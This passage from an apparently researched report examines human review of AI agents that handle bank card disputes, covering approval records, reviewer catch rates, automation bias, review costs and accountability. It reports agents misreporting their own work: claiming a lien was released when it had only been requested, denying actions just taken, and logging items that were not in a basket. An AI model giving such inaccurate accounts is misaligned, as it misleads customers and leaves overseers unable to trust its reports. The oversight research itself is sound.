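Kurz and colleagues also tie each approval to a particular action, but they don't test whether an approval is authentic, which the ChainIT design addresses directly. Their binding is broader, though, because it includes the state of the case. A digest of the $140 credit would still match after the shop's refund, because the credit itself hasn't changed. ChainIT catches the refund by checking policy and evidence again, so a bank that adopted the digest but skipped the second check would still overpay the customer.

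A bank may not need cryptography for its own disputes. ChainIT's main argument is that other organisations can't verify approvals held inside a bank's systems, but a final credit to the bank's own customer normally stays within those systems. A protected database entry that lists the approved details and becomes unusable after one payment would provide much of the same protection. The digest is more useful if an outside supplier runs the agent, or if the bank worries that an employee could alter an approval after giving it. The paper supports the design with worked scenarios, not tests.

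Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't protect against an authorised person who colludes in a fraud or is deceived about the payment. If the agent's summary misleads the reviewer into approving the wrong credit, the system will still produce strong proof that the reviewer approved it.

### What the record must contain

If our customer complains in September that the bank took too long, or an auditor picks her case from a sample, somebody has to be able to reconstruct the decision. Combining the requirements of Kurz and colleagues with ChainIT's, the record should include:

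- the dispute, the account, the amount and the disputed payment, under an identifier that stays the same when the system retries
- the agent's proposal, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy behind it
- the rule the bank had authorised and the rule the software actually applied
- the evidence available at the time, stored so that somebody can still open it, and the alternatives the agent could have chosen
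- who approved or rejected the proposal, when, under what authority, and what they saw on the screen
- the result of each check at execution, with the order of events such as a merchant's refund
- what the gate sent to the ledger and whether the ledger confirmed it
- later events, such as a reversal or an appeal, as new entries linked to the old ones

Kurz and colleagues describe two payments with the same amount, timing and outcome. In both, the software chose a slow check that saved staff effort over a fast one that would have spared the customer a wait. In the first case, the bank had authorised that priority. In the second, the bank had given an instruction to put the customer first, but it was reversed before it reached the software. An ordinary transaction log would be identical for both payments, so it couldn't settle the customer's complaint about the delay. In the paper's tests,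 reversing the priority changed the chosen check in 96 of 576 situations, and in every one of them the software followed the instruction it had received.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of these records. In another Bank-World task, agents had to update a review note but keep its statement that the supporting documents were already attached for the person making the decision. They lost that statement in 31 of 32 attempts. If the system adds each update as a new entry, the old note survives even when an agent writes a bad new one.

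The record also has to distinguish what the agent requested from what the bank's systems completed. One Bank-World agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it. Huyut found agents denying actions they had just taken. Because agents make both kinds of error, the chat can't serve as the record.

Finally, the bank can't show everyone the whole record. If it denies a US customer's claim, the customer can ask for the documents it relied on. But as Blackburn and colleagues point out, the bank must not disclose whether it has filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities about possible crime. The system therefore needs to store material about these reports separately from the start, so that an employee answering a complaint can hand over the evidence without revealing whether a report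 exists.

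## Whether the reviewer catches errors

Approval records can show that a reviewer approved a $140 credit, but not whether she read the file. A reviewer who signs everything the agent proposes adds cost and delay without making any decision safer. Researchers have tested people in similar roles, including bank staff, law students checking court files and users approving an AI agent's actions. Some improved the results a great deal and others hardly at all.

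### What the reviewer needs

If the agent proposes to deny our customer's claim because the order came from a device the customer had used before, the reviewer has to work out whether the evidence supports the denial and whether anything is missing. Backbase's list covers most of what the reviewer should see, but the agent will usually have written the summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary can only check whether the agent's account is consistent.

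*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes one participant who used an agent to order a pizza with some extras. The agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

In a dispute, the reviewer needs the equivalent of the basket beside the summary:

| Original evidence | Mistake it can reveal |
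|---|---|
| All the customer's messages, in her own words | The agent recorded fraud, although she had said that her son had her card details |
| The merchant's documents, open at the relevant page | Somebody signed for the parcel at a different address |
| The bank's own list of completed actions | The agent filed a dispute and told the customer it hadn't |
| The account as it would look after the action | The merchant has already refunded the payment |
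| A checklist of evidence that hasn't arrived | The agent proposed a denial before the merchant replied |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends showing the user's original instruction word for word, with the exact action, its combined effect and links to the supporting events. In a dispute, the customer's description of the payment would replace the instruction.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool built for court files. A language model picks out quotes and tables, and ordinary software discards any it can't find in the original document. The reviewer can open the page with the passage highlighted. This design makes it hard for the model to invent evidence, but a real quote can still mislead a reviewer who doesn't read the text around it.

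The reviewer also has to be able to act on a doubt, for instance by phoning the customer, changing the proposal or keeping the case open. Disagreeing shouldn't take more work than agreeing, but in ServiceNow's software it does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent or revoke its access to tools. That authority would help a reviewer who finds the same mistake in five files in one morning.

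### Experiments on people who check machines

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small.

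Within that average, when the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

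Human review may help more with some parts of a dispute than others. A reviewer can probably check a delivery address better than an agent that misread it. Judging from a chat whether a customer is lying about a purchase is more like spotting fake hotel reviews, so the reviewer's sign-off may add little.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green questioned policies that let many governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversaw the final decision. Legislators had not looked closely at whether people could provide this oversight. If they can't, Green argued, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without preventing the harm. A bank could create the same problem by telling its regulator that a human makes every final decision.

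In a later experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

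Disputes differ from loans, but the same difficulty applies to both. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't notice that an agent denies more claims from one neighbourhood than another. The bank has to look for that in its overall figures.

The experiment closest to an approval gate is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Its 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an AI agent, such as sending a file to an auditor. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

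| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

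Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but the estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people using either of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

The volunteers came from social media and had no training in the work, so a bank's reviewers may do better. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe. If a bank's agent errs in 6% of cases, a reviewer sees about 16 sound proposals for every bad one and will find it harder to stay suspicious.

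In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a similar test with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. Twelve of them let the agent read recent bank transactions that it didn't need.

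Some of the actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so not all of these approvals were mistakes in the way a wrongful denial would be. The participants' confidence is more worrying for a bank. People using the weakest of Yan's three designs blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, yet they felt as much in control as people using the other two. Asking reviewers how in control they feel would therefore be a poor test of whether their review works.

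Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found something similar when they redesigned the screen on which users check an agent's finished work. They tested it with 12 employees of a large technology company. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct answers out of 48. But when participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 before. Some explained that the agent's plan had seemed reasonable. A much larger study is needed, but a neat case file could have the same effect on a reviewer.

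*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed defects while feeling confident. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A dispute reviewer would make the same mistake if she confirmed the name, amount and account in every file but never asked whether somebody had phoned the customer before the payment.

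Worledge and colleagues got the most encouraging results, on a task closer to reviewing a dispute file. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the company by default, but only after checking that its documents meet the legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 such cases, with or without recommendations from the tool described above.

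Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were also slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although these differences could be due to chance. The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for a specific fact that they could confirm quickly, such as the date of the last payment.

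There is less evidence on serious defects. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of their 11, and aided students rejected nine. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which real court staff may not have.

People do not always defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. *Man and machine* (2026) cites several studies of courts in which officials often overrode the algorithm's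 recommendation.

Trained dispute staff will probably catch more errors than volunteers recruited online. But a bank can't use a catch rate from pathology or the courts to predict its own, because the rate depends on the kind of error and how easy it is to see in the file.

### What a weak reviewer does to the break-even loss

In the earlier example, with a 6% error rate and a $25 review, a reviewer who catches half the errors leaves 3% of decisions wrong. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten, 5.4% of decisions remain wrong, and the break-even loss rises from about $833 to about $4,167.

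With k as the share of errors that the reviewer catches, review is worthwhile when

L > c / (k × p_a)

If a wrongful denial costs $2,000, reviewers must catch at least 21% of errors (k) for their sign-off on denials to be worth paying for. A bank that doesn't know whether its reviewers catch half of the errors or a tenth can't tell whether they meet that threshold.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer never spoils a good proposal. In the four-screen experiment, the screens that led people to approve fewer unsafe requests also led them to reject more safe ones. Suppose our reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly overturns w of the correct proposals. The error rate after review is

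p_h = (1 − k) × p_a + w × (1 − p_a)

If w is 1%, p_h rises from 3% to 3.94%, and the break-even loss rises to about $1,210. When w reaches about 3.2%, the reviewer adds as many errors as she removes.

The bank can tolerate more mistaken overturns when the reviewer checks denials, because overturning a correct denial means paying a false claim of $400, while catching a wrongful one saves $2,000. If the reviewer catches half of the wrongful denials and overturns 3% of the correct ones, she saves the bank an average of $60 per case and loses it about $11. After paying $25 for her time, the bank is about $24 better off per case. If she catches only one in ten wrongful denials, the saving falls to $12 and the bank loses about $24 per case.

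### Six hundred hours a month

Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they have time to read. If a bank receives 10,000 disputes a month and its agent escalates 30% of them, staff have 3,000 cases to review. At 12 minutes each, that takes 600 hours. A full-time reviewer might have 120 hours a month for case work after meetings, training and leave, so the bank would need five reviewers.

The 12-minute figure is an assumption, and few figures have been published. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses a median of six minutes per alert and notes that no public source exists for that number. Its assumed times vary widely, so about one alert in ten would take 13 minutes or more. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed 14.1 minutes on average to check a debt case thoroughly.

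Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At those rates, if each review takes 12 minutes, 10,000 disputes would require 784 hours of review with the first system and 592 with the second.

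If the bank hires three reviewers instead of five, they have 360 hours for the same 3,000 cases, or about seven minutes each. If a data breach then doubles the number of disputes, they have less than four. They will read less of each case to keep up with the growing queue and meet the legal deadline, even if nobody tells them to.

Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each default judgment request, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests and found that the court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The attorneys weren't using the researchers' tool, so automation bias doesn't explain the missed defects. Too little time can turn a review into a formality even without an AI recommendation.

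Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The finding about frequency is based on few cases.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that a language model checking drafts for planted errors caught more of them when it was allowed to look up more lines. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but a person who has time to open one document instead of nine faces much the same constraint.

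Shorter reviews can look like a saving even when they cost more overall. If 60 of 1,000 proposed denials are wrong, twelve-minute reviews that catch half of the errors prevent 30 wrongful denials and cost $25,000. Four-minute reviews cost about $8,300, but if they catch only one error in ten, they prevent six. The bank's accounts show the saving of almost $17,000 but not the cost of the other 24 wrongful denials, which is $48,000 at $2,000 each, much of it borne by customers.

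Escalating more cases "to be safe" can therefore backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each escalation uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and in its demonstration safety was highest when the agent escalated only some of its actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each case. When a bank reaches the limit, it can add reviewers or pay more of the doubtful claims, both of which are better than spending less time reviewing each denial.

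### Testing and improving the review

A bank can reduce automation bias by hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has made her own decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this using more than 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as assessing medical images, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. In this version, a person and an AI assess each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

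This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, which is when a bank wants a reviewer. When people had the correct answer and saw wrong advice from the AI, they kept their answer 80% of the time. An independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the same cases tend to mislead both people and AI.

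The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, so the result may not hold for a better agent. If a is the agent's accuracy, h is the accuracy of each reviewer working alone and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h)

The terms cover the cases where the first reviewer and the agent are both right, and those where only one of them is right and the second reviewer agrees with that one. With a 94% accurate agent and 85% accurate reviewers, the final decision is right 96.2% of the time. With 80% accurate reviewers, the figure is 94.1%, barely better than the agent alone, and with less accurate reviewers it is worse than the agent alone.

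Independent judgment also takes more staff time. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, which would add 132 to 294 hours to our bank's 600. Independent judgment therefore makes most sense for proposed denials, where the bank could treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate further or pay the claim, instead of letting a second vote settle it.

Having a second reviewer check every denial is simpler. If the first reviewer leaves errors in 3% of cases and the second catches half of them, she prevents $30 of loss per case at a cost of $25, which is barely worthwhile. If seeing her colleague's signature means she catches only one in ten, she prevents $6, so she should work without seeing the first decision. She should also be one of the bank's best investigators, since Berger and colleagues found that their method lost its advantage over ordinary advice when the second person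 was a weak performer.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a test that banks could adapt. Working fraud analysts reviewed transactions whose fraud scores fell in the doubtful range. They could approve a transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst. Escalation was more likely to produce the right decision but took far more time. A test that allows only approval or rejection would leave out escalation, the option a careful reviewer may need most.

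Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. The bank puts files with known errors into the queue without telling reviewers which they are, and does not apply the resulting decisions to real accounts. Twenty files per reviewer would be enough to tell a good reviewer, who catches half the errors, from a poor one, who catches one in ten. The good reviewer would find about ten errors and the poor one about two, so a pass mark of six would misclassify either of them about 2% of the time or less. Five reviewers would need 100 files, which would take 20 hours in total to review.

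Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the agent's real ones, such as a missing phone call or a wrong date. If they are all mismatched names, reviewers will learn to look for mismatched names. The test also needs correct files that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Planted cases show whether reviewers catch errors, but they may not teach reviewers to catch them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. A bank also can't easily predict who will be good at catching errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people's attitudes to AI predicted their success at checking its suggestions better than demographic factors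 did.

None of these remedies reaches the 7,000 disputes that the agent doesn't escalate. A random 2% audit would cover 140 of them a month and take 28 hours. If 6% were wrong, the auditor would find about eight errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 3% and 11%. After six months of audits, the bank could narrow that range to about 4.5% to 8%. It should also audit some signed-off cases, since those contain the errors that both the agent and the reviewer missed.

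Many banks will want to track overrides because their software already records them, but a low override rate is ambiguous:

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 18% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors left after review | 0.2% | 16.2% |

A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have got worse or the reviewer may have become quicker to object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish a person's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell errors from sound recommendations, from her criterion, which is the amount of evidence she needs before she acts. A manager who sets a target for overrides can quickly change the criterion without improving sensitivity. The bank can measure the two separately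 by planting cases with erroneous recommendations and cases with sound ones. The override rate then becomes useful as a warning that something has changed.

Successful appeals reveal mistakes that affected real customers. The bank should trace each mistake back to what the agent proposed and what the reviewer saw. But a low number of appeals is weak evidence of good decisions. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. If wrongly denied bank customers appealed at the same rate, 30 wrongful denials would produce about two appeals.

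### Who answers for a wrong denial

The reviewer's name is on the approval, so she is the easiest person to blame when a denial turns out to be wrong. Yet she didn't choose the agent, write the summary or set her workload. If the bank gives her four minutes for a file that takes 12, it has made some of her mistakes almost inevitable. Critics of human sign-off say the reviewer in such a system takes the blame without real control, and the bank can treat a fault in its process as one employee's carelessness.

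Defenders reply that somebody has to answer for the decision. Berger and colleagues point out that the law can hold a human expert accountable, but not an algorithm. A customer who has lost $140 gets a more practical benefit, because a named decision-maker can explain why the bank didn't believe her, listen to details the agent never asked about, and change the result. Without one, she may have to argue with the same agent that denied her claim.

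That is a good argument for giving the customer someone to appeal to, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer who signed. A senior colleague who had no part in the denial would find it easier to admit a mistake. The customer's legal claim is against the bank in any case, because Regulation E makes the institution responsible for investigating.

Inside the bank, people should be held responsible for what they could see and change. If the customer's message about her son was on the reviewer's screen and she had time to read it, the reviewer should answer for missing it. If the agent's summary left the message out and the screen offered no way to open the chat, whoever approved that design should answer for the error. A manager who cut the time per case should answer for the errors that followed. An investigator can distinguish these cases using the gate's record of what was on the screen and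 the time the reviewer spent.

The reviewer also needs a way to return a file marked "could not check" without harming her performance figures. If she can only approve or reject, she will have to sign some files she couldn't check, and those will look like any other approval in the record.
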